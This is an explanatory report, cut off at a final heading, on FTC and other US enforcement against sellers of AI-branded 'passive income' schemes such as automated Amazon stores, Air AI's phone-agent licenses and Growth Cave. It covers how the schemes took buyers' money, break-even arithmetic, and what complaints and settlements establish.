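# Fraud schemes that promise passive income from autonomous AI

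## What is being sold and which authorities act against it

Fraud schemes that promise passive income from autonomous AI sell a business or an investment that supposedly runs itself. The seller charges several thousand dollars, sometimes more than a hundred thousand, and promises that software will run an online shop, find customers for a small firm, or trade in financial markets. Sellers use "passive income" to mean money that arrives every month with little or no effort from the buyer. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has sued a series of these sellers since 2022 and has repeatedly alleged that few buyers earned what the sellers promised.

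This report covers schemes in which a buyer pays for software that will supposedly do the work and bring in income. The seller may have a working program, a poor one or none.

Much of what people call AI fraud lacks that combination. Criminals clone a relative's voice to ask for bail money, or fake a celebrity's endorsement with a deepfake (a synthetic video or recording of a real person). The victim need not know about the AI in these frauds, whereas in a passive-income scheme it is part of what the seller claims to offer. Scamicide's *Scam of the Day* (2024), a consumer-warning column, similarly distinguishes between using AI to make phishing emails more believable and merely mentioning AI as a lure. One seller can do both, for example by using a deepfaked celebrity to advertise a self-running investment account. The passive-income scheme in that case is the account that the video advertises.

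Other cases involve a false claim about AI but no promise of income. In August 2026, for example, the FTC (2026) finalized orders that require Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total for allegedly misrepresenting "Active Listening", a supposedly AI-powered marketing service. Lawyers and regulators use the term "AI washing" for untrue or unsupported claims that a product uses AI or that its AI achieves something.

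### An offer older than the AI label

On November 16, 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the FTC sued DK Automation, several related companies, and their two principals, Kevin David Hulse and David Shawn Arnett. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2022), the pair sold a "100% Turnkey Amazon Empire" that "generates passive income on autopilot." Packages cost $5,000 to $100,000, and buyers also had to provide working capital for stock. One sales document showed $50,000 of working capital growing into a store with $140,458 in revenue and $10,914 in profit after 13 months, with perhaps $200,000 more from selling the business. The package requiring that much working capital typically also carried a $100,000 setup fee.

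In these Amazon packages, "automation" mostly meant that other people did the work. Hulse told viewers that his team would do "99% of the heavy lifting," choosing the products and suppliers, while Amazon brought in the customers. In January 2022, the company added a cryptocurrency program built around a trading bot, which is software that places trades automatically. The sellers said its algorithm would trade "even while you sleep" and told buyers to expect returns of 65% to 84% a year. Access typically cost $9,800 plus $297 a month, or $19,800 for the higher tier, and in some instances as much as $85,000. The company also sold online courses for up to $1,997 and a product-research software suite bundled with coaching.

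A single seller already offered the self-running store, the software with coaching and the trading bot, and the FTC's complaint did not mention artificial intelligence. The FTC alleged that few if any buyers earned the advertised income and that many, if not most, lost money. One man paid $150,750 and made no net operating profit in two years. He replied to everyone on a company email to ask whether anyone else was profitable. Many answered that they were not, and the company later threatened to sue him for disparagement.

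Sellers were making similar earnings claims long before Amazon existed. In April 2022 the FTC had sent the company a Notice of Penalty Offenses, a formal warning about practices the agency has ruled unlawful in earlier cases. The notice's section on money-making opportunities relies on rulings from 1941 to 1980. The agency cited a 1956 decision against Washington Mushroom Industries to show that it is unlawful to claim falsely that buyers need no experience.

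Hulse and Arnett settled as the FTC filed suit. The FTC put the total judgment at nearly $53 million, roughly what the companies had allegedly taken from buyers between 2017 and 2021, but the settlement suspended part of it because the defendants could not pay. The agency does not collect a suspended sum unless the defendant turns out to have lied about their finances. The defendants had to hand over at least $2.6 million, and in March 2024 the FTC began sending buyers $2.8 million in refunds.

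AI later added mainly a new explanation for why the buyer would not have to work. This explanation helps salespeople. Buyers who are told "my team will do it" may ask about the team, but those who have seen a chatbot write a business plan may find it quite plausible that a program can run the business too.

### Three kinds of offer

An automated store is an online shop, usually on Amazon or Walmart, that the seller promises to build and run for the buyer. Automators and Click Profit, which both advertised AI, sold such stores.

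Other sellers offer an AI tool with coaching or with the right to resell the tool. Buyers are supposed to earn money by using the software in a business or by finding customers for it. The main example is Air AI, which the FTC has sued. The company allegedly promised that small businesses could earn as much as $250,000 (Melton, *FTC's Case Against Air AI Highlights Ongoing Enforcement Trend*).

Trading bots are closer to an investment. Some sellers charge for a program that connects to the buyer's own trading account, as DK Automation did. Others take the buyer's money and say they will trade it. This difference strongly affects which agency steps in.

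### The cases since 2023

In outline, the sequence after DK Automation runs as follows.

- August 2023: the FTC sued Automators, whose buyers had put $22 million into online stores, by the FTC's figure. The owners later agreed to surrender millions in assets.
- September 2024: the FTC announced Operation AI Comply, a group of five actions over AI claims, three of them against store sellers.
- 2025: the FTC pursued Click Profit and, in August, Air AI. It also settled with several of the store sellers it had sued earlier.
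- January 2026: the FTC announced settlements with all defendants in Growth Cave, a business-opportunity and credit-repair operation that had allegedly taken about $50 million.
- March 2026: Air AI and its owners accepted a ban on marketing business opportunities. CFO Dive reported an $18 million judgment, largely suspended, and an actual payment of $50,000.
- 2026 also brought charges over trading bots, including those concerning Backward Hat Capital.

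Operation AI Comply, which writers often cite as the moment when US authorities turned on this trade, was a group of five actions that the FTC (2024) announced on September 25, 2024. Two of them did not involve passive income schemes: DoNotPay had advertised a "robot lawyer," and Rytr sold a writing tool that could generate fake customer reviews. The other three concerned online stores. Ascend Ecom had allegedly defrauded buyers of at least $25 million. Ecommerce Empire Builders sold training for almost $2,000 and finished stores for as much as $35,000. FBA Machine had allegedly cost its buyers more than $15.9 million. The sweep was partly a matter of presentation, because the FTC had already sued FBA Machine in June and grouped that case with four new ones.

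The store cases also had more lasting political support than the sweep as a whole. Officials have so far agreed on acting against sellers who make up income claims, even when they disagree about how far to regulate AI products. All five FTC commissioners voted for each of the store complaints, but they split 3–2 over Rytr, with Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson voting against. The FTC later set the Rytr order aside in response to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. It carried the store cases through after Ferguson became chairman in 2025. The owners of Ecommerce Empire Builders and FBA Machine accepted bans on selling business opportunities in May and July of that year, and Ascend's operators also accepted one.

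As of mid-November, the FTC's list of business-opportunity and franchise matters shows no new case about AI and passive income in the second half of 2026. The closest matters involve older kinds of business. In September the FTC (2026) took action against Amway, a multilevel marketing company whose participants earn from their own sales and from those of people they recruit. In October it settled with a martial arts franchisor. According to the law firm newsletter *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* (October 13, 2026), the FTC alleged that buyers were told they could run a studio in fewer than 15 hours a week, and the defendants agreed to pay $1.85 million. That claim is close to a promise of passive income, though with staff doing the work instead of software. The lack of new AI cases is weak evidence that the trade has shrunk, because investigations take months or years, courts sometimes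 keep a new suit sealed until they have frozen the money, and another agency may have the case.

### Which authority handles which offer

Jurisdiction depends mostly on what the buyer gets for the money, and hardly at all on whether AI is involved.

If the buyer gets a business, a course or software, the case usually goes to the FTC. The agency's basic power comes from Section 5 of the 1914 FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. It also enforces the Business Opportunity Rule. According to the FTC's complaint against DK Automation, the rule covers an offer when a seller invites someone to enter a new business, requires a payment, and promises to provide outlets, accounts or customers, including online ones. An automated store fits this description. Sellers have an interest in denying that the rule applies, since it requires them to give buyers written disclosures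 before the sale. When a consumer asked Hulse about those disclosures in a 2021 question session, he answered that his company was not offering a business opportunity.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) acts when the offer is a security. Besides shares and bonds, securities include any arrangement in which people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from the efforts of others, under the Supreme Court's 1946 decision in *SEC v. Howey*. If a seller pools buyers' money and claims that a bot is trading it, the arrangement will often meet that test. The SEC also pursues AI washing by companies that raise money from investors in the ordinary way. CFO Dive cites its 2025 action against Presto Automation, a restaurant-technology company.

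The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) covers futures, foreign-exchange trading and other derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. It can also act against fraud in the sale of commodities themselves, and courts have held that bitcoin is a commodity. A bot that supposedly trades currencies or crypto futures therefore usually falls under the CFTC's authority, and a pooled fund that uses such a bot can fall under both the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

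The boundaries between these authorities are less clear than they look in the statutes. Automators promised "passive investment income," according to the FTC, and a store that someone else runs for the owner's profit closely resembles profit from the efforts of others. Most stores probably stay with the FTC because each buyer has a separate shop and account, with no common pool. The DK Automation bot attached to the buyer's own trading account, which also made it look more like a service than a fund.

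State officials can act on their own or alongside the federal agencies. Attorneys general enforce state consumer law, and state securities regulators can order a seller to stop offering unregistered investments. Florida joined the FTC in suing RivX, a "trucking automation" company whose buyers paid $75,000 or more for trucks they often never received. Nevada joined the FTC in suing IM Mastery Academy.

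None of the three federal agencies can send anyone to prison. That requires a criminal case by federal or state prosecutors, who usually charge wire fraud, securities fraud or conspiracy and tend to reserve prosecution for conduct that looks deliberate. A case brought by the Department of Justice is not necessarily criminal, because the department also files civil suits on the FTC's behalf, as it did, together with Wisconsin, against the operators of an alleged timeshare-exit scam.

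### What a complaint, a settlement and a conviction establish

A complaint opens a civil case and contains one side's account. The FTC files one when it has "reason to believe" that someone is breaking the law, as the agency's lawyers wrote in the DK Automation complaint. The agency's judgment deserves some weight because it often follows a long investigation with bank records and undercover calls, but no court has tested it. The loss figures are also untested. They usually enter the public record through a complaint and are then repeated as if they were findings.

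A temporary restraining order is a short emergency order that can halt a business and freeze its assets. A judge who grants one has concluded that the agency will probably win, but that conclusion is provisional, and the judge may have reached it before hearing from the defendant.

Most of these cases end in a settlement. The parties write a stipulated order, and its bans and payments bind the defendants once a judge signs it. The allegations remain unproven, since defendants who settle with the FTC commonly neither admit nor deny them. In September 2024 the FTC said that a federal court would decide each of the three store cases in Operation AI Comply. The operators of all three later settled, and no court ruled after a trial on whether they had deceived anyone.

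When a court rules against sellers after a civil trial, one can state as fact what they did. In the Sanctuary Belize litigation, over a real-estate scheme with no connection to AI, the FTC went to trial in January 2020 and won that August. The court entered a $120.2 million judgment, and the defendants appealed and largely lost. A default judgment carries less weight because the court accepts the allegations after the defendant fails to answer.

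A conviction requires either a guilty plea or proof beyond reasonable doubt, a higher standard than in civil cases. In a fraud case it also establishes intent to defraud, which the FTC does not have to prove. However, a conviction covers only the counts in question. A bot seller who pleads guilty to one count of wire fraud admits that count and any facts stated in the plea agreement, but the other charges in the indictment remain accusations.

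## How automated online stores take buyers' money

Click Profit sold automated stores from at least 2021 until March 2025, when a federal court in Florida halted the business at the FTC's request. Buyers paid a five-figure fee for the store and then paid for the goods. Most public information about these sales comes from the FTC's *Plaintiff's Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025). In August 2025 the FTC announced a proposed settlement with the company and its operators, so the details below remain allegations.

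### One purchase from Click Profit

Buyers usually first saw Click Profit in an advertisement on a search engine, a social network or BizBuySell, a site that lists businesses for sale. The company's Google ads in 2024 guaranteed sales of up to $150,000. Co-founder Craig Emslie fanned himself with cash in the company's promotions, and on TikTok he presented an Amazon store that he said had made more than $100,000 in seven days. Most of these figures were for sales, and much of that money has to pay for the goods and Amazon's fees, but a reader can easily mistake sales for income.

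The ads linked to a website where people could "apply" to invest by answering a few screening questions and leaving their contact details. A salesperson then arranged a video call. One salesperson claimed that customers usually saw returns of 60 to 120 percent on their cash. One prospect received a recorded testimonial from a man who said he woke up every morning to another $10,000 in his bank account. Emslie also promised a full refund if a store failed to reach $100,000 in sales within a year, and the company offered to buy back unsold stock. Emslie said these guarantees left "a ZERO% chance you lose money."

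The buyer then chose a package. On one price list, "bronze" cost $45,000 and gave the buyer 65% of the store's net profit, "silver" cost $60,000 for 70%, and "gold" cost $75,000 for 75%. Click Profit kept the rest. Buyers paid separately for inventory. A salesperson told one prospective bronze buyer to add $10,000 for it, which would have brought his payment to $55,000 before the store sold anything. Buyers typically paid several thousand dollars more for inventory several times a year.

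After paying, the buyer opened a store, nearly always on Amazon, with help from a Click Profit representative. Many buyers waited months before they could sell anything, and some stores never opened. The company had promised famous brands and displayed their logos on its websites, but it mostly stocked generic and off-brand goods, including makeup applicators, drying racks, food storage bags and paper clips.

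By mid-2024, Amazon had blocked, suspended or shut down about 95% of Click Profit's stores. About 78% were not operating at that point, and presumably some of the others had reopened after a suspension.

When a store did bring in money, Click Profit often required the buyer to put the revenue back into the business, supposedly for new stock. It threatened to close one man's store unless he paid back his entire share of the profit.

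Buyers who asked Click Profit for refunds found its staff much harder to reach than before the sale, and the company generally refused. Some people recovered part of their money or stock after hiring a lawyer or complaining to the Better Business Bureau, a private organization that collects complaints about companies. Click Profit told the Bureau that it had no product or service costing $45,000 and that a competitor had made up one complaint.

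The contract also had a non-disparagement clause that barred buyers from criticizing the company anywhere, even truthfully. One man who had invested his life savings posted negative reviews after Click Profit dropped him as a client. A lawyer hired by Emslie threatened to take everything the man and his wife owned, including their home and pensions. The man agreed to remove the reviews and asked about a partial refund. Emslie replied through the lawyer with an obscenity. US law voids such clauses in standard contracts that customers cannot negotiate, but someone who has just lost his savings may not want to risk a court case.

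### The AI that supposedly chose the products

Patrick McGeoghean, another co-founder of Click Profit, said the company's private software used AI and machine learning to find the most profitable products for each store. According to the sales pitch, 16 developers had spent more than three years and nearly $5 million building this "super computer," which had generated around $100 million in sales. Emslie called it an "AI-backed bot" and said it analyzed more than three and a half years of sales data. Choosing products is a believable task for software, and beginners have little way to judge whether it is done well.

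The FTC alleged that this technology did not exist. Its lawyers stated this without qualification in the summary of their complaint, but in the detailed section they wrote only that the defendants did not "appear to employ" advanced proprietary AI. Their evidence was mainly the stores' stock, which included paper clips and drying racks. These seem unlikely choices for a $5 million system, though a bad program could have picked them too. The evidence for the allegation about the stores' earnings is stronger because the figures came from Amazon.

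### What the stores earned and what they needed to earn

Click Profit had about 230 stores on Amazon as of mid-2024. About 14% had never sold anything, and about another third had sold less than $5,000. The median store had lifetime gross sales of around $14,000. After Amazon's fees, about 21% of the stores had earned nothing, about another third had earned less than $2,500, and the median was about $7,200. The average store made sales for 6.7 months.

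The FTC's announcement of the case described the $2,500 as gross sales, but in the complaint both that figure and the $7,200 are the amounts left after Amazon's fees. Neither is profit, because buyers still had to cover the cost of the goods, Click Profit's charge of at least $3 per shipment, and the profit split.

Receipts of $7,200 would recover 13% of the $55,000 a bronze buyer had paid. The buyer would still be about $47,800 short, even if Click Profit took nothing more and the store never needed more stock.

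How much would a store have to sell before its owner recovered the fee? The calculation needs the fee, the store's profit margin and the buyer's share of the profit:

sales needed = fee ÷ (profit margin × buyer's share)

If a store makes 20 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, a bronze buyer's 65% share is 13 cents. Recovering $45,000 at that rate takes about $346,000 in sales, nearly 25 times what the median store sold in its lifetime.

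A 20% margin is generous even by the standards of companies selling these stores. Empire Ecommerce, an earlier business of the men behind Automators, promised margins of 8 to 20 percent, according to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Relief* (2023). The FTC's *Second Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2024) reproduces a profit calculator that Passive Scaling, which later became FBA Machine, showed prospects. It assumed a margin of about 17%. To recover the bronze fee, the Click Profit buyer needs about $407,000 in sales at 17% and about $865,000 at 8%. Click Profit advertised an average profit of $142,833 on yearly revenue of $446,509, a margin of 32%. At that margin, the buyer would still have to sell about $216,000 of goods to recover the fee. According to the FTC, no Click Profit store came close to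 $446,509 in revenue over its entire life.

Buyers who chose a better package needed more sales to break even. At a 20% margin, a gold buyer keeps 15 cents of each dollar of sales instead of 13 but has to recover $75,000, which takes $500,000 in sales. The gold package costs $30,000 more, so the extra two cents per dollar cover the upgrade only after the store has sold $1.5 million of goods.

The same arithmetic undermines the guarantee, because a store with $100,000 in sales would have met Emslie's target even though the bronze buyer would have received only $13,000.

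Actual margins may well have been negative. Amazon's fees seem to have taken about half of the median store's sales, although the median fees and median sales may come from different stores. Passive Scaling's calculator allowed 18% of revenue for Amazon's fees and 65% for goods. A store that spends half its revenue on fees and anything close to 65% on goods loses money on each sale.

### Four other sellers

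Purchases from two other sellers worked in much the same way, judging by the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2024) against Ascend Ecom and its *Plaintiff's Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2024) against Ecom Genie. The table compares these two sellers with Automators and FBA Machine. All its figures are the FTC's allegations, and the date beside each total is the complaint's date.

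| Seller | What buyers paid | AI claim | Total taken or lost | What happened to the stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automators, earlier Empire Ecommerce | Empire: $10,000 to $125,000, plus $15,000 to $80,000 in working capital and 35% of profit. Automators: $35,000 to $65,000, plus 30% of profit | "AI machine learning" to raise revenue; later, AI to find top-selling products | Over $22 million (August 2023) | Fewer than 10% of Empire's stores were active in June 2022, and most of those had closed or been suspended by October |
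| Ascend Ecom | $30,000 to $80,000, plus access to at least $15,000 for stock and a share of profit | Proprietary software and an AI tool the company said it had built | At least $25 million (September 2024) | Amazon and Walmart suspended many stores and later terminated them |
| FBA Machine, earlier Passive Scaling | Passive Scaling: typically $30,000 to $500,000. FBA Machine: $35,000, plus $40,000 to $50,000 for stock. Both took 35% of profit | An AI-powered tool for adjusting prices | At least $15.9 million (October 2024) | 76% of 461 Passive Scaling clients had gross sales of $60,000 or less; 86% of 42 FBA Machine clients had $15,000 or less |
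| Ecom Genie, earlier Valiant and Lunar | Typically $30,000 at Valiant and $30,000 to $35,000 at Lunar, plus stock and a share of profit | None in the complaint | At least $12.1 million since 2022 (October 2024) | No sales at all for 58% of 238 Valiant clients, 13% of 331 Lunar clients and 12% of 17 Ecom Genie clients |

Empire Ecommerce is a different company from Ecommerce Empire Builders, which the FTC sued in Operation AI Comply. The totals are not strictly comparable because the sellers operated for different lengths of time. Digital Policy Alert's *Southern District Court of Florida issued ruling against Profitable Automation* gives a later figure for the Ecom Genie group of at least $13.9 million as of July 2025.

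The AI claim seems to have made little difference to what buyers received. Ascend began selling stores in 2021 and added AI to its pitch only around 2023. Ecom Genie's group charged similar prices for the same kind of store, and the FTC recorded no AI claim by the group. The claim may have helped Ascend find more customers, but its $25 million total combines the years before and after the change.

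Commentators sometimes add AI claims that are not in the regulator's complaint. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's article *FTC Shuts Down AI-Driven Business Opportunity Scheme* says Ecom Genie allegedly promised income "through AI tools," but the FTC's complaint does not allege this. A count of AI-related frauds based on summaries like this one will be too high.

### Which marketplace rules the stores broke

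Many of these stores used dropshipping, in which a shop sells goods it does not have and gets another business to send them to the customer. Empire combined this with retail arbitrage, buying from one retailer to resell at a higher price elsewhere. When a shopper ordered from a client's Amazon store, Empire bought the item more cheaply from another retailer, charged it to the client's credit, and had that retailer ship it to the shopper. The client was supposed to profit from the difference in price.

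According to the FTC, Amazon allows dropshipping only if the store owner appears as the seller of record, meaning the business legally responsible for the sale. The retailer that ships the order must not appear as the seller. Empire's stores routinely broke this rule. The method probably led to these violations because retailers normally ship orders with their own packaging and paperwork, and Empire never handled the parcels.

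In the Ecom Genie case, the FTC described the rule more strictly, saying that Amazon and Walmart prohibited the dropshipping model altogether. The difference may reflect which form of dropshipping its lawyers meant. Steven Mayer, who ran Valiant and Ecom Genie, acknowledged the prohibition in marketing videos while promoting the method.

Amazon and Walmart also suspended stores for other reasons. The FTC listed intellectual property violations, processing errors and used items sold as new among the reasons for suspensions at Passive Scaling. Amazon suspended some Valiant stores for selling defective products.

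Several sellers also offered a model called Fulfilled by Amazon, or FBA. The store owner buys stock wholesale and sends it to Amazon, which ships it to customers. This avoids the problem of another retailer's name on the parcel, but the owner has to pay for goods before anyone has ordered them. Click Profit's stores, which the company supplied from its own warehouse, were still suspended. The FTC attributed the suspensions to violations of seller policies but did not specify which policies.

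Suspensions were probably so common because one company ran hundreds of stores in the same way, so a practice that broke the rules in one store was likely to break them in all the others. Marketplaces can also suspend honest merchants, so a single suspension proves little about a seller. Bad luck or an overzealous marketplace is much less likely to explain a suspension rate of 95%.

A suspension stopped the owner's sales and locked any earnings still in the account, while the credit card bill for the stock remained due. Appeals often took months. Amazon does not let the owner of a suspended store open another, so in many cases Empire told clients to apply using someone else's name and photo identification. None of the replacement FBA stores that Empire planned ever opened.

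Empire told many prospects before they paid that it knew how to avoid suspensions and had an "insider" who could get stores reinstated.

### Why the seller profits when the store fails

The seller collects most of its money before the store opens. Click Profit, for example, charged $45,000 for its bronze package and took 35% of the store's profit. Even at a 20% margin, a store with the median gross sales of $14,000 would make $2,800 in profit, and the company would receive $980 of it. The store would have to sell about $643,000 of goods for the company's share to equal the fee. A company in this position earns far more by finding another buyer than by improving a store it has already sold.

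Fees of $45,000 on 230 stores would come to about $10.4 million. The actual total was probably higher, since buyers' payments typically exceeded $50,000. Entrepreneur's *‘Passive Income’ Amazon AI ‘Scheme’ Allegedly Scammed Customers* attributes a figure of at least $14 million to the FTC, whose complaint mentions only "millions."

Some of the fee went toward recruiting more buyers. Empire paid Daniel Baldus-Strauss more than $1.5 million in commissions for referring over 60 clients, roughly $25,000 per client. He told his social media followers that his Empire stores earned him significant passive income. According to the FTC, the Amazon store that Empire ran for him was unprofitable, and Amazon eventually suspended it.

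The seller can also earn money by supplying the store. Bratislav Rozenfeld, the owner of Passive Scaling, owned separate companies that provided software for $99 a month, bought inventory, hired virtual assistants and handled warehousing. Clients did not know he owned them all. These companies performed real services in at least some cases, so a client who visited the warehouse would have seen goods and workers. But the client paid for the stock and bore the loss if it did not sell.

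A seller that hopes to stay in business has some reason to want its stores to succeed, because it needs the referrals and truthful testimonials they produce. But testimonials are easy to fake. Valiant posted sales figures from a "client" who was actually its employee, and Automators used Empire employees in some of its success stories. Several former Empire employees told the FTC that the company's profit projections were completely fabricated.

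Conditions and a long wait weakened the refund guarantee, which ought to change these incentives by making the seller pay for failure. One Ascend contract allowed a client to request a buyback only after 36 months, during a 45-day window. The refund covered the unrecovered part of the $60,000 service fee but not the cost of add-on services, and Ascend could decide whether to buy back unsold stock. The contract also treated a suspension of the store as a breach by the client, with an exception for what it called a "Prohibited Action." A client whose store Amazon had closed might therefore have had to argue about the cause before getting any money. The 36 months began with the first sale, so, read literally, the contract would never have allowed a client to request a buyback for a store that never opened.

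Passive Scaling promised refunds to clients who had not recovered their initial investment after 18 months. Around October 2023, it told clients it was pausing all refunds for 120 days, including those it had already agreed to in settlements. It planned to pay the refunds later out of the monthly profits from active clients. One client who had requested a refund in August 2022 learned that he was number 13 in the second batch. By then, Rozenfeld was selling the same kind of store under the name FBA Machine.

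### The same offer under new names

Complaints can deter new buyers, and some companies have threatened clients who make them. Passive Scaling warned one client who had filed a complaint that her contract carried a fine of more than $25,000 for harming the company's reputation. Newsio's *Promises of passive income on Amazon led to death threats* (2024) reports that an Ascend client named Sanford, who had invested $35,000, received an email saying he would be safe only if he removed his harsh review from the rating site Trustpilot.

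When threats fail, the seller can start again under another name and change little else, as the history of Ecom Genie shows. Mayer and a partner set up Valiant in September 2019. A year later, Valiant emailed its store owners to deny rumors that it had gone out of business and to announce that it would take no new clients because of existing clients' problems. Mayer admitted in a YouTube video that Amazon had suspended 35% of clients' stores. Clients began to sue in early 2021. That summer, Valiant sued 21 former clients for breach of contract, but it eventually dropped the suits. By then, clients could no longer reach the company.

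In 2022 the business returned as Lunar. Another man was its public face, while Mayer ran it, in his own words, "behind the scenes." Lunar promised Walmart stores with sales of $50,000 a month within six months. The FTC found no evidence that the group had produced an operating Walmart store, and the median Lunar client on Amazon averaged $2,355 a month in sales, before expenses. When one buyer complained, Lunar told him that it had no assets in the United States and would ignore arbitration. He started arbitration and then heard that the company named in his contract had no connection to Lunar.

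Mayer reappeared under his own name in April 2023 with Ecom Genie, a few months before Lunar closed its bank accounts. The new company's sales video had several slides almost identical to Lunar's. Its website showed testimonials with the Ecom Genie logo in which clients talked about their success with Valiant. In one video, a woman posing as a client claimed profits of around $22,000 a month. She had worked for Lunar and later became Ecom Genie's customer relations director.

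By spring 2024, Ecom Genie was presenting itself as an honest alternative to its competitors. It estimated on its website that 99% of them broke FTC and state rules by making false claims and earnings promises. The same site contained earnings claims without the disclosures required by law.

The fourth company, Profitable Automation, had a different chief executive, Trevor Duffy Young, who incorporated it in Ohio in October 2023. A buyer who looked up the company would have found no obvious link to Mayer, but bank records revealed that about two-thirds of the money it received went on to Ecom Genie. In June 2024, Profitable Automation supplied more than 80% of the money entering Ecom Genie's accounts, excluding transfers between those accounts.

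Mayer kept his personal following when the company names changed. He had built an audience on YouTube by displaying a luxurious life supposedly paid for by his own Amazon stores, and he used that audience to launch Valiant. In June 2024 he was still inviting more than 300,000 Instagram followers to message him about getting a store. He advertised himself as a provider "since 2019," which counted his time with Valiant as experience even though Valiant's lawsuits remained tied to the old name.

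Ascend used at least half a dozen names. In July 2024, one of its former salespeople told a consumer that his current employer, ACV, had nothing to do with Ascend, but the FTC alleged that they were the same operation. Empire's owners instead sold their company for $100,000 in November 2022. The buyer got the client list but none of the financial assets, and clients immediately sent him many complaints. He sued the former owners for fraud the next month.

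In January 2023 the same owners started Automators. This time they described their company as a middleman and earned commissions by sending buyers to other firms that would run the stores. By the time the FTC sued them that August, their latest partner appeared to be Ascend.

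## How AI tools, coaching and resale rights are sold as a business

People who buy AI tools, courses or licenses run the business themselves, with software that will supposedly do most of the work, whereas the owner of an automated store pays someone else to run it. The reasons these buyers fail are also harder to establish. Amazon's records show what a store sold, but someone who earns nothing from a course may have had poor lessons, a poor idea or too little time.

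Air AI, an Arizona company, sold software, coaching and resale rights together. Its software was closer to a real AI agent than anything the store sellers offered. An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that carries out a task over many steps and chooses its own actions. By August 2025 the company had taken roughly $19 million from buyers, according to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025). Air AI settled with the FTC, so the agency's account of what buyers received remains an allegation.

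### What Air AI's software could do

Air AI's main product was a "conversational AI," sometimes called Odin, that spoke to people on the phone. The company advertised that it could hold calls of 10 to 40 minutes in a human-sounding voice, had "infinite memory," and could act on its own in more than 5,000 other applications. One marketing video compared it with an average sales representative, who takes vacations, burns out and costs $115,000 to replace. The company claimed that the AI worked around the clock, needed "zero management," and let a customer "instantly hire 100,000 reps." DLA Piper, the law firm that published *FTC's latest AI washing case* (2025), had suggested earlier that month that the agency might turn to claims like these, about AI agents and tools that reduce headcount.

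The FTC's lawyers called Odin's technology faulty but did not allege that it was fictitious. They wrote that it often could not place calls to businesses, schedule appointments, take down email addresses or answer questions accurately. To make it function at all, buyers had to write an answer in advance for every question a caller might ask. Some people who bought it as part of a package never got access.

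The most detailed evidence comes from one license holder, who spent months building a test agent for a building company. It had to answer questions about a few floor plans and book follow-up meetings. The agent read aloud parts of the script that were not meant to be spoken, hung up on people moments after they answered, and struggled to transcribe basic information. He found ways around many of the faults, but the agent kept departing from the script and made up answers to questions he had not prepared for. He decided he could not show it to the building company.

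The software could reach people by phone and respond to them, at least in this test. Language models often make up answers, which suggests that the product used a real one. The FTC gave no failure rate and did not say how many customers found the software useful, so the complaint does not show whether this man's experience was typical. The case against the advertising is stronger than the case against the technology, because a program that needs a prepared answer to every question does require management, whatever its failure rate.

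### The package and the right to resell

Many buyers got the software, or a promise of it, as part of an "Air AI Access Card" that cost $15,000 to $30,000. The card also included an automatic dialer, a checkout and financing platform, lessons on starting an online coaching business, and a promised analytics tool that never appeared. Air AI promised daily one-on-one coaching with its founders, but the FTC alleged that buyers got group calls with little chance to ask questions.

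When Air AI could not deliver these services, it began selling licenses to use and resell its conversational AI. The licenses typically cost $25,000 to $100,000, although some buyers paid as little as $9,800. Air AI charged for the AI by the minute, and a license holder who brought in another business would receive a share of what that business paid. The company also promised a thousand "pre vetted" leads, meaning business owners who might become customers. Because of that promise, the FTC could challenge the license sales under the Business Opportunity Rule, whereas it challenged the Access Card sales under its telemarketing rule.

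Air AI's videos gave examples of what a license might earn. A client using ten AI representatives would bring the license holder $10,000 a year, and a client using 12,000 would bring in $1 million a month. Both work out to $1,000 a year for each AI representative. At that rate, someone who had paid $100,000 for a license would need ten of the smaller clients for a year to recover the price, and those clients would have to want to keep using the product. According to the FTC, many license holders could not resell the AI to anyone.

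In the worst case, according to the videos, a buyer could resell the license "at breakeven – or even a large profit." The next buyer would then be paying for a license that had failed to earn the previous buyer an income.

When the FTC (2025) announced the suit, it said buyers had lost as much as $250,000. In its complaint, it put the figure at $100,000, the highest price of a license. Melton's article describes $250,000 as promised earnings, but this seems to be the loss figure from the FTC's announcement.

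### What Growth Cave automated

Growth Cave charged $3,500 to $9,800 for its main program, which taught people to create an online course and sell it through YouTube advertisements. Founder Lucas Lee-Tyson offered to have his team do all the work "without you having to lift a single finger," and his videos promised $20,000 to $50,000 a month in passive income. According to the FTC's *First Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025), the company also said that its AI software, GrowthBox, would "automate nearly 100 percent of the process."

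GrowthBox users had to upload their own advertisements, set appointments and type in the messages the software could send to potential customers. They also had to come up with a course, rewrite template scripts, and test different advertisements until the results met Growth Cave's targets before the company would let them start selling. Coaches could take days to answer a question, and some buyers had five or more coaches. Advertisements that passed the test often attracted no customers after the launch, and most buyers never made a sale.

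Growth Cave's experts frequently told these buyers to attract customers by claiming that people would make a lot of money from the course, the same kind of promise that had brought the buyers to Growth Cave.

A second program, which cost $4,800 to $6,800, trained people to sell by phone and text message. Growth Cave guaranteed graduates a placement with one of its "wealthy business owner" clients. It placed only a few, and their employers were buyers of the course program who were struggling to sell anything.

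Customers began suing in March 2024. That year Lee-Tyson started selling PassiveApps through another company, LLT Research, which the FTC later added to its suit. He said a proprietary AI system and his team's support would let buyers launch a phone app within 14 days. The price was $1,999, or four payments of $699 ($2,796 in total). For about $10,000 more, he would launch the first app for the buyer. The FTC challenged the testimonials and the lack of evidence for the earnings claims, but did not say in its account of PassiveApps how well the AI worked.

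Before hearing from the defendants in the Growth Cave case, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California provisionally found in its *Order Granting Plaintiff's Ex Parte Application for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) that they had made false or unsubstantiated earnings claims. It also barred them from misrepresenting that their products would bring income with little or no effort, or would use AI to maximize revenue. The settlements of January 2026 contain a similar clause about AI. DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving “AI-washing”* (2026) reads the clause as covering both forms of AI washing. On that reading, a seller with working software could still violate it by misleading buyers about the software's effect on profits.

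### Publishing.com and the AI label

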